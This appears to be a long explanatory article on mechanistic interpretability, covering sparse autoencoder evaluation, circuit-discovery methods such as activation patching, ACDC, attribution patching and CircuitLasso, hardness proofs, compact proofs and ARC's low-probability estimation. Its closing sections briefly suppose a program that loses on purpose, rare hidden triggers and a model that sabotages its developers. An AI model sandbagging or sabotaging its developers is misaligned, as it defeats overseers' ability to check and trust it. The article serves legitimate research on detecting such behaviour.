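The nearly fixed version also scored 0.88 for how readable its latents were, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With so many latents, some will match a concept such as sentiment by chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on the usual tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

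That conclusion is fair, but training does achieve something. No single random version matched the trained SAE on both probing and editing. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on those two tests. "Nearly fixed" also understates how far the latents could turn. The limit was about 37 degrees, which is enough for a latent to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it when training began. When the team allowed only about 18 degrees, the editing score was still 0.68, although probing fell to 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general.

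### Known and unknown concepts

Researchers have also compared SAEs with other tools on practical tasks, and Korznikov and colleagues point to several discouraging results from 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on such tasks and made SAE research a lower priority. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested ways of steering a model, which means changing its activations to push its output towards a concept. Even simple methods did better than SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also cite a study of probing by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly.

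Unsurprisingly, an SAE does worse than a linear probe when researchers already know what they want to detect. Suppose a company wants to detect requests for legal advice and has a thousand labelled prompts. It can train a probe on the model's activations to find the direction that best separates these requests from other prompts. An SAE learns its directions beforehand, without the labels, by reconstructing activations from all kinds of text. Its closest latent might respond only to court cases. The SAE also discards whatever it fails to reconstruct, which might include something useful. A larger SAE would offer more latents to choose from, but the probe is the better method for this job and takes far less compute.

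Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that such tests don't measure what SAEs are useful for, which is discovering unknown concepts and not acting on known ones. A probe can't find a concept nobody has thought of, because it has to be trained on labelled examples. An SAE at least produces a list of candidates that a person or an AI system can look through. This defence fits the evidence on dictionary size quite well. If the aim is to get ideas, it doesn't matter much that the list is incomplete or that another SAE would divide up the concepts differently.

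A good label is weak evidence of a real discovery. Experiments with random networks show that SAE latents can get good labels even when the network has learned nothing. A researcher who found a promising latent could check whether it reappeared with other seeds, then change it and see whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted. Compute helps because both checks are easy to repeat for thousands of latents, but neither can reveal a concept that no latent represents.

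### Features that follow a curve

Curved features cause trouble for steering as well as for SAEs. Goodfire's 2026 post *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model that takes in images of a simulated car in a valley and predicts the next image. When Goodfire's researchers plotted the model's internal vectors for images with the car in different places, the points formed a curve. Neighbouring points represented neighbouring positions of the car.

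The researchers then tried to move the car by changing the vector. The car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill when they changed the vector along the curve. When they moved the vector in a straight line from one position to another, it passed through regions the model had never learned to handle, and the image became garbled. Some straight paths crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position represented by that part.

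The circle of months shows why a straight path can fail. If January is at (1, 0) and July is at (−1, 0), the point halfway along a straight line between them is (0, 0), which is equally far from every month and represents none of them. The point halfway along the curve is April. Smaller steps along the straight line would still pass through the middle of the circle, so more compute won't help until somebody drops the assumption that the path is straight.

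It is less clear how often this matters in language models. The car model is tiny, and Goodfire's researchers knew in advance to look for position. Goodfire acknowledges that straight directions often work well, and Anthropic needed only one to change how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in tests.

Goodfire's second example counts more against the claim that SAEs are good at discovery. Using a new method that needs no labels, its researchers found a curved structure in a language model along which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, "car" is further along and "wire" is at the other end. They then listed the 23 SAE latents that together reconstruct this structure. The latents' automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, Norwegian names and the sides of triangles, but none was about rhyme. A person reading the labels one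 at a time would almost certainly not have discovered the rhyme concept.

This is one example, chosen by Goodfire, which has an alternative to promote and left the details of its method for later posts. Goodfire still calls SAEs valuable for breaking a model down at scale, and says that researchers can rebuild curved structures from SAE latents. If so, the latents hold the necessary information and the mistake is to read each one separately. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) find that SAEs can capture a curved structure in either of the ways already seen with the circle, using a few latents together or many that each cover a short stretch. Either way, researchers have to work out which latents belong together.

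Working that out could take a lot of compute. Goodfire expects AI research agents with tools designed for curved structures to help by collecting facts about networks at scale, which people can then study for general laws. The agents would do much of the work, but only after researchers had changed their minds about what shape a feature can have.

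## What it costs to find a circuit

Even with a good list of features, researchers have to find the circuits that connect them, and a network has far more possible connections between its parts than parts. Finding the connections that matter now takes thousands of times less compute than it did in 2022, mostly because of better methods rather than bigger budgets. The effort needed to work out what those connections do has not fallen nearly as fast.

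### A circuit found by hand

One of the most closely studied circuits lets a model complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

The basic tool for this work is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted version with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The researcher then runs the original sentence again, but replaces one head's output with its output from the corrupted run, and the model recalculates everything after that head. If the model still strongly prefers "Mary", the head probably wasn't providing anything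 necessary for the task.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". If swapping one head's output lowered the difference to 1.56, "Mary" would be only about five times as likely, and the head would clearly matter.

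The team mostly used a refined version called path patching, which changes what a head sends to some later components but not to others. This separates heads that write the answer directly from heads that act through other heads. The researchers traced the influence backwards from the output and found 26 heads in seven groups. In the main chain, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group passes this information to a third, which the team called name movers. These heads then pay less attention to "John" and copy the remaining name to the output.

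Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit on its own by fixing all the other heads at their average activations. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But this test is not enough, because other heads can replace the ones that are disabled. When the team had earlier disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% for this reason. A reader of Gao's essay raised this problem as an objection to interpretability in general.

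A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether they still behave alike. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could test only a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst cases found subsets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning, so the extra computation showed that the explanation was incomplete but not what was missing.

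The explanation was still good enough for the researchers to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary having a good day before the sentence about John's gift, the share of cases where the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23%. They admitted that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

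### One run per connection

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), a team that included one of the same researchers, automated part of this work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They noticed that most circuit studies followed the same steps. Researchers chose a behaviour, some prompts that produce it and a way to measure it, and decided how finely to divide the network. Then they patched one part after another until they had removed everything the behaviour didn't need. The team's program, ACDC, automates only the patching.

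ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the value passing along it with the value from the corrupted prompt and runs the model. It then compares the new predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

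The compute needed to find a circuit depends on the number of connections to test. All the components share one running vector, so almost any of them can influence any later one. GPT-2 small has 32,923 connections when each head's three kinds of input are counted separately, and ACDC may have to run the model once for each. One search on the indirect-object task took eight minutes on a single graphics processor, but it used a simpler network diagram that didn't separate the inputs. Some larger searches took several hours.

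The eight-minute search found nine heads, all among the 26 that people had found, and those nine were enough to do the task. In another task, the model had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. Some heads in the indirect-object circuit make the correct answer less likely, and ACDC found them only at a very low threshold, which also included many heads the original study had not reported. The results also depended heavily on the measure used. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the connections in the known circuit from the rest, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On the task about years, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the measure earlier researchers had designed for the task.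 A person has to choose the measure before the search starts, and running the search for longer doesn't correct a bad choice.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Attribution patching avoids running the model again for every connection. It estimates the effects from slopes, which show how much the result would change if an activation changed slightly. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model. A backward pass works back from the result and gives the slopes for every activation at once, as happens during training. For a single number,

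estimated effect = (corrupted activation − original activation) × slope.

Suppose an activation is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the slope of the logit difference with respect to that activation is −0.4. The estimated effect of swapping the original value for the corrupted one is (5 − 2) × −0.4 = −1.2. A researcher needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass to get these numbers for all the connections.

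Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked connections this way and kept the highest-scoring ones. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* states the general rule for the cost: that 2025 paper gives it as roughly n × k forward passes for activation patching, with n prompts and k components to test, and roughly n forward and backward passes for attribution patching. With 50 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 small's full set of connections, the comparison is:

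| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run per connection | 50 × 32,923 = 1,646,150 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 50 × 2 = 100 | 50 |

A backward pass takes about twice as much computing as a forward pass, so attribution patching needs about 8,000 times less computing here. The advantage grows with model size. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of connections to test, but attribution patching still needs only three passes for each pair of prompts, although each pass takes longer.

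The estimates are rough because the effect of changing an activation often levels off, so a slope measured at the starting point can be misleading. In the example above, the real effect might be −0.6 instead of −1.2. Syed and colleagues checked the estimates on a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large. The method also fails completely with KL divergence, which is at its minimum before any activation is changed, so every slope is zero.

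Even so, the rankings recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks. Rough estimates can be enough to identify which connections matter most. The team also ran ACDC on the connections that attribution patching had kept, and the combination did better than attribution patching alone. If attribution patching cut the list to 1,000 connections, for example, ACDC would need at most 1,000 runs instead of 32,923. A later version, EAP-IG, gets better estimates by measuring the slope at several points between the original and corrupted values.

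These methods made circuit search far faster within a few months. No plausible budget increase would have had the same effect so quickly. The improvement didn't require a new idea of what a circuit is, so it falls between scaling a fixed method and making a conceptual breakthrough. AI agents could plausibly find similar improvements, because anyone can measure how much time a method saves and how many known connections it recovers.

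Syed and colleagues pointed out, though, that the score rewards a method for finding what people found earlier, even if those people made mistakes. It also can't test a method on behaviours that nobody has explained yet. For those, researchers have to rely on faithfulness and similar tests, which several different circuits may pass.

### Finding circuits without interventions

Work from 2026 has cut the cost again. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, dropped interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records a network's activations on many inputs and tries to predict each component from the ones before it:

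predicted xⱼ = a₁ⱼx₁ + a₂ⱼx₂ + …

Here xⱼ is the activation of component j, and each a is a weight. The method finds the weights without a backward pass, by minimising the squared errors of these predictions plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and the weights that remain are the circuit's connections.

The team compared methods on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. An error is a connection that a method either missed or wrongly included:

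| Method | Average errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about three times faster than EAP-IG. Yin and colleagues call the two methods' accuracy comparable but don't claim to have shown that it is equal. A more flexible version of CircuitLasso made slightly fewer errors, 2.84 on average, but took 3.7 times as long.

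CircuitLasso is fast, but it looks for parts that vary together, which may not be parts that affect each other. On sentences from linguistics publications, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues think it did so because the two often occur in the same sentences. A researcher could check such a link with an intervention, and would need only a few interventions once the fast search had produced a short list.

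The speedup matters more for SAE latents, because a large dictionary can contain a huge number of possible connections. In one test, the team wanted a nine-billion-parameter model to predict people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to rank the relevant latents, while an older method based on interventions took 908. These times exclude the work of a person who had to go through the latents and decide which were about gender. If that took an hour with either method, the 8.5 times faster search would cut the total only from about 75 minutes to 62, making the whole job about 1.2 times faster.

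### A search policy that carries over

The methods described so far search from scratch for every behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trains an AI system to do the searching. Its input is a diagram of GPT-2 small with 3,000 candidate connections preselected by EAP-IG. At each step, the system can remove between 1 and 30 connections, remove all of one component's outgoing connections, or stop. It receives a reward for shrinking the circuit and a heavy penalty if the circuit's faithfulness falls below a target.

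Khadka trained the system on four versions each of three tasks: indirect objects, later years and code documentation. He then tested it, without further training, on seven other behaviours, including acronyms, pronouns and simple logic puzzles. It found faithful circuits for some of them. On a scale where 1 means the circuit's predictions match the full model's, it scored 0.997 on pronouns but only 0.83 on one of the logic puzzles. Brief extra training on each new behaviour raised the lowest score to 0.89.

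The system had learned something general about removing connections. With the extra training, it soon produced circuits of a few hundred connections, while systems trained from scratch still had circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger after more than twice as much training on the task. The system also kept some connections that EAP-IG had ranked low. When Khadka removed these, faithfulness fell on nine of the ten behaviours he checked, so the system wasn't just copying EAP-IG's ranking.

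This is a small working version of the case study's plan to train research agents on scored tasks. But ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours. The table shows four of the behaviours, with the number of forward passes in brackets. The last three were new to the system, and its results for them include the extra training, but the pass counts cover only the final search.

| Behaviour | ACDC: connections | EAP-IG: connections | MechRL: connections |
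|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Pronouns | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Acronyms | 103 (3,401) | 100 | 445 (2,427) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (9,599) | 2,000 | 700 (2,551) |

ACDC needed fewer than 32,923 passes here, probably because it can skip the connections into a component once it has removed every connection out of it. If ACDC took 11,918 passes on the indirect-object task, attribution patching's advantage there would be about 3,000-fold instead of 8,000-fold.

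Khadka doesn't claim that the learned search saves compute overall. Training it took about 600,000 forward passes. ACDC averaged about 8,300 passes per behaviour and the frozen system about 2,500, so the savings would offset the training after roughly 100 behaviours. The extra training takes about 40,000 passes per behaviour, far more than ACDC needs. Khadka also tested only GPT-2 small and had to leave out the induction circuit, because it would have needed about 16,000 candidate connections.

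### Finer parts, and the hours spent reading them

Heads and whole MLPs are coarse parts. If a search identifies the MLP in the ninth layer as important, a person still has thousands of neurons to look through. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use finer parts. Its researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute, and put it in place of the model's own MLPs. This replacement model is made of latents that people can label, and the graph shows how those latents influenced one another on a single prompt. The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin is one example.

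Anthropic reported that the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. To study a prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction for the replacement model's errors, which makes the outputs match but leaves part of the calculation unexplained. The graphs gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of a few dozen words. If every prompt took three hours, each satisfying account would take about 12 hours of work.

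Since then, the preparation has come to take much less compute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers may not need to train a second network. Many researchers had turned to SAEs partly because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large. Arora and colleagues argue that they seemed so large because earlier comparisons used the output of each MLP, where the neurons' activations have already been mixed together. When the team used the activations just before this mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

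A better way of estimating effects, called RelP, closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents. RelP needs one backward pass, while the older method needed ten in the team's tests. It holds some of the network's more complicated steps fixed at their values on the current prompt, which makes effects easier to trace through them. Arora and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the verb must agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the circuits were about as small as those made from SAE latents. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts.

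This result weakens the case that larger dictionaries will solve circuit finding. Choosing a better place to measure helped as much as training an SAE for this purpose, and it took almost no compute. The result doesn't show that SAEs are useless for discovering concepts, or that each neuron has a clear meaning, and a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand.

The team's version of the Dallas example shows this. The search automatically found 257 neurons that helped Llama answer "Austin". The researchers then picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. These matched the groups Anthropic had found in a different model. The researchers strengthened or weakened each group, and for five of the six this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed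 role. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

That is good evidence for the groups they chose. But the 23 neurons are only about 9% of the 257, so the explanation leaves out most of what the search found. Connections are even more numerous, and the team needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness on the verb task. Arora and colleagues say that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system that groups and describes the neurons automatically, and other teams are giving this job to AI agents.

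### Finding a part and saying what it does

In the indirect-object study, path patching showed that three heads near the end of the model had a large effect on the answer. To find out what these heads did, Wang and colleagues first looked at which word the heads attended to, which was usually "Mary". This suggested that the heads might copy any name they attended to, so the researchers designed a test with many names. The heads copied the name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Path patching found the heads, but people had to guess what the heads did and think of a way to check.

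Sometimes the list leaves out part of the answer. In the small model that completes code documentation, earlier researchers had found one head that does two different jobs at different places in the text. ACDC found the head but treated all its positions together, so its results couldn't show both jobs. A finer search could have separated the positions, but it would have been much slower, and someone would have had to decide that positions mattered. Knowing a head's usual type can also mislead researchers about what it does in a particular circuit. The indirect-object circuit contains induction heads, which normally help a model continue a repeated phrase, but here they seem to pass the position of the repeated name to other heads.

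Conmy et al. and Khadka both say their programs automate only the search. So far, compute has brought the largest and best-measured gains in finding a circuit's parts. This may be enough to switch off an unwanted behaviour, since a person can disable a circuit without understanding it. Predicting how the model will behave on new kinds of input also requires an explanation of how the circuit works.

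### Paying for a model that is easier to read

If reading circuits is the slow part, a developer could use compute to make them smaller rather than to find them faster. Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. These are the readable models that Gao cites as progress towards full understanding. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

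If reading time fell in proportion, a circuit that takes four hours to understand would take 15 minutes. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. A developer that spends $100 million on training would need $10 billion to $100 billion to train an equally capable sparse model. Gao's plan to start with GPT-1 is sensible because GPT-1 is so small by current standards that the extra cost is affordable. For the largest models, the method would have to become far more efficient.

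Some sparsity may require nothing extra, because developers already build it into their models for other reasons. Arora and colleagues point out that many recent models send each input through only some of their MLP neurons, and they suggest that such designs could make circuits easier to find. A fully readable sparse model, by contrast, would mainly help a developer willing to use it in place of an ordinary one. Its circuits might suggest what to look for in the ordinary model, but a developer would still have to check, because the two could do the same task in different ways.

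## Limits that a larger budget does not remove

Even a small model has too many possible circuits to test them all, so every fast method for finding circuits skips nearly all of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a circuit can include or leave out each one, so there are 2^144 possible circuits, or about 2 × 10^43. Testing a billion billion of them every second would take about 7 × 10^17 years, roughly 50 million times the age of the universe. Each extra head doubles the number of circuits, so a budget a thousand times larger would allow an exhaustive search over only about ten more heads.

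A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, but anyone can sort the pack in a few minutes without trying each order. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) make this point about search spaces in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* and ask whether circuit finding has a similar shortcut.

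### What the hardness proofs cover

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Adolfi and colleagues applied it to multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons, and worked out how hard it is to answer many questions a researcher might ask about a circuit. In the table, "hard" means that no method can answer the question for every network without taking impractically long as networks grow. The hardness results rest on an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept.

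| What the researcher wants | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the behaviour | Hard |
| A circuit that reproduces it and has no unnecessary parts | Hard |
| A small set of parts whose removal changes the output | Hard |
| A small set of parts to patch so that the output changes | Hard |
| The number of circuits that work | Hard |
| A working circuit with at least one essential part ("quasi-minimal") | Manageable |
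| Neurons that are active on one set of inputs and not on another ("gnostic") | Manageable |

Many of the hard questions stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough. The difficulty can also depend on whether a circuit must explain the network's behavior on one input or on all of them. A network with 100 on-or-off inputs has about 10^30 possible input combinations, so checking even one circuit against all of them would take a huge amount of computation.

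A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find, at least for one input, but it explains much less than a minimal one. Suppose GPT-2 small completes a sentence correctly with all 144 attention heads on and fails with all of them off. A researcher can number the heads and switch on only the first 72, then try fewer after each success and more after each failure. After at most eight tests, the researcher will find that the model succeeds with, say, the first 61 heads on but fails with the first 60. Head 61 is essential to this circuit, but many of the other 60 may contribute nothing.

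A search that removes heads one at a time until every further removal would break the circuit can still leave unnecessary parts in it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which develops search methods with provable guarantees, proves that its own step-by-step methods have this limit. For example, one head might add 5 to the score for the right answer while another subtracts 5. Removing either head alone could change the model's answer, so the search keeps both, although removing both would change nothing.

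These proofs are about the worst case. They show that some networks are hard to analyse, but those could be networks built to encode a difficult puzzle, so the proofs don't show that the networks people train are hard to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that a good method could use.

Training itself is a reason to take this caveat seriously. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that training is hard in the worst case even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. According to *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023), training two-layer networks remains hard when the number of input dimensions is fixed. Developers nevertheless train models with a trillion parameters. However, they accept any weights that perform well, whereas an interpretability researcher needs an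 explanation of the particular weights in front of them. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, the existence of good weights is also no reason to expect a search to find them with a realistic amount of compute. Likewise, a good explanation may exist without being practical to find.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

A search that succeeds may have found only one of several circuits that work. A made-up network with four neurons shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1:

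A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

C = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

D = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.5C − D

The network answers yes if its output is above 0.25. A researcher can keep each of the four neurons or set it to zero, which gives 16 possible circuits. Six of them give the right answer on all four inputs, and two of those six have no unnecessary neurons. One consists of A and B, which check whether the inputs differ. The other consists of C and D, which check that at least one input is 1 but not both are.

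A researcher who found only A and B would have a simple explanation that fits every normal input. But when both inputs are 0.5, that explanation predicts an output of 0, meaning no, while the full network outputs 0.5 and answers yes. The explanation would also mislead someone trying to remove the behaviour. Switching off A and B leaves all four of the network's normal answers unchanged, because C and D can produce them alone.

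Even testing every candidate explanation of a trained network can leave more than one that fits. Researchers found this in multilayer perceptrons trained on logical functions, which were small enough to test exhaustively. When they looked for circuits first and then worked out what those circuits compute, they found several that reproduced the same behaviour. When they started with algorithms and looked for matching parts of the network, several algorithms matched. Even a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. For example, a neuron that is high only when both inputs are 1 is an AND gate if "high" means true, but its opposite, a NAND gate, if "high" means false.

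A search that stops at its first success shows one way the network could work, but does not rule out others. With more compute, researchers can find more candidate explanations and test them on unusual inputs. Such tests would have distinguished the two circuits in the made-up network. If several candidates survive, though, somebody has to decide which explanation is better. That decision matters more for ruling out hidden behaviour than for building a practical tool.

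The data used in a search can also affect which circuit it finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that varies, like the result of an opinion poll, and separates the sources of that variation. It recommends that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are. For instance, they could run the same search on 100 samples of prompts and report how often each head appears. Extra compute helps with this, but a circuit that appears every time may still not be the only one that works.

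### Proofs that use an explanation

Running a small enough model on every possible input and counting the mistakes proves exactly how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this work an explanation of the model can replace. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and different random starting weights, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

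The model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the list is 12, 50, 3 and 49, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and most of the rest to 49.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs that the model gets at least a certain share of all lists right. For one proof, they showed that it is enough to test simplified lists, which keep the largest number and the last number and use at most one other number from the original list. For the list 10, 50, 20, 30, the simplified versions include 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. If the model is right on all the simplified versions, it must be right on the original. The shortest proofs also rely on the description of how attention works, and assume the worst case for anything the description leaves out.

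| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Test simplified lists | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Testing simplified lists instead of every list takes about four million times less computing and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The gap in computing would grow quickly with longer lists. According to the team's formulas, lengthening the lists from four numbers to ten would multiply the computing needed to test every list by about 170 billion, but would multiply the computing for the simplified test by only about six.

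The 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 lists unproved, but the models get only about 13,000 wrong. The lower guarantees are lower because the proofs establish less, not because the models make more mistakes. A rare trigger could be among the unproved lists.

One of the team's mathematical tricks roughly doubled a guarantee, from 35% to 70%, with about the same amount of computing. It prevents a proof from combining two worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. In situation A, the first part is 5 and the second is within 1 of 0. In situation B, the first part is 0 and the second is within 1 of 5. The total is never below 4. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately adds 0 from situation B to −1 from situation A, and concludes only that the total is at least −1. The trick moves the predictable 0 or 5 from the second part into the first,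 so that in both situations the first part is 5 and the second is within 1 of 0. Adding the worst values then gives the correct minimum of 4.

Better explanations also led to better guarantees. Proofs of the same type tended to guarantee more for trained copies whose attention followed the simple description more closely. Researchers can therefore compare explanations without relying on how convincing they sound.

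But the method has trouble with small errors that have no pattern. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is usually around 10. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's weight tables separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, researchers have to choose in those cases between a long calculation and a weak guarantee. Their model had only one layer and no MLP, and the choice gets harder with larger models.

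### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now mostly aims for good estimates, which can assume that random errors cancel, as they usually do. ARC measures its success against random sampling, or running a model on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* attributes most of the group's recent progress to this more specific goal, so choosing a better question seems to have helped ARC more than extra compute did.

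*Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the conjecture behind this work, which is that if random sampling can estimate something about a network, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. Such a method would be most valuable for rare events. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

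ARC has some evidence for the conjecture in networks with random weights. Its method starts with statistics such as the average and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. For example, if the sum entering a ReLU follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is about 0.4, which can be calculated without sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, over a ten-million-fold range of compute budgets. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the compute.

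ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimates that are competitive with sampling on several other problems. One is counting the ways to satisfy a random list of logical conditions, a kind of problem that is very hard to solve exactly in the worst case. This supports the view that useful approximate answers are possible despite hardness proofs.

Trained networks are much harder for this approach, because training gives the weights structure that the method has to account for. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) claims success only for wide, untrained networks. ARC also keeps a collection of tiny trained models as test cases. One has just 432 parameters, and ARC's *AlgZoo* says that matching sampling on it would be "a major research breakthrough". A commenter on a later ARC post claimed to have calculated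 this model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the group in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. ARC is betting on this, and also that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, though he gives the second bet less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

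If both bets succeed, a larger budget will help a great deal. ARC wants an automatic search that handles larger models by using more compute, and Christiano is prepared to drop any method that scales worse than training. Even so, people might not be able to understand what the search finds. For a chess program that sometimes loses on purpose, ARC's method would give a lower estimate of the program's chance of winning in those games, but it would not show that the program was losing on purpose. Someone would still have to know which probabilities to estimate.

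### Predicting an agent without running it

Another objection is that some systems can't be predicted any faster than by running them. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay from late 2022, bases this objection on computational irreducibility. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. An ecosystem may allow no such calculation, because each change alters the conditions for the next, so the only way to learn exactly what will happen is to let it happen. The essay argues that an advanced AI agent acting in a complicated environment will probably be like the ecosystem. If so, the most efficient way to predict the agent is to run it in that same environment, and studying its circuits won't be quicker.

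The essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, as a warning, and attributes its failure to irreducibility. The project's failure is weak evidence about neural networks. Several readers thought bad management could explain it equally well, and neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains.

The main reply is that people rarely need an exact prediction. A reader called Erik pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a very strong chess program, without running it, but that someone who knew roughly how it worked could still predict that it would win. Another reader noted that people predict one another fairly well from goals and habits, without simulating anyone's brain. A third complained that the concept of irreducibility defines predictability as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees.

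The essay's author accepted that rough predictions are possible, but expected them to be limited in scope and thought an agent's internals were a poor place to look for them. The disagreement then depends on what people want to predict. "AlphaZero will usually win" is still true if AlphaZero loses a few games, but one exception makes "This model will never sabotage its developers" false, so that prediction may depend on details that rough predictions leave out.

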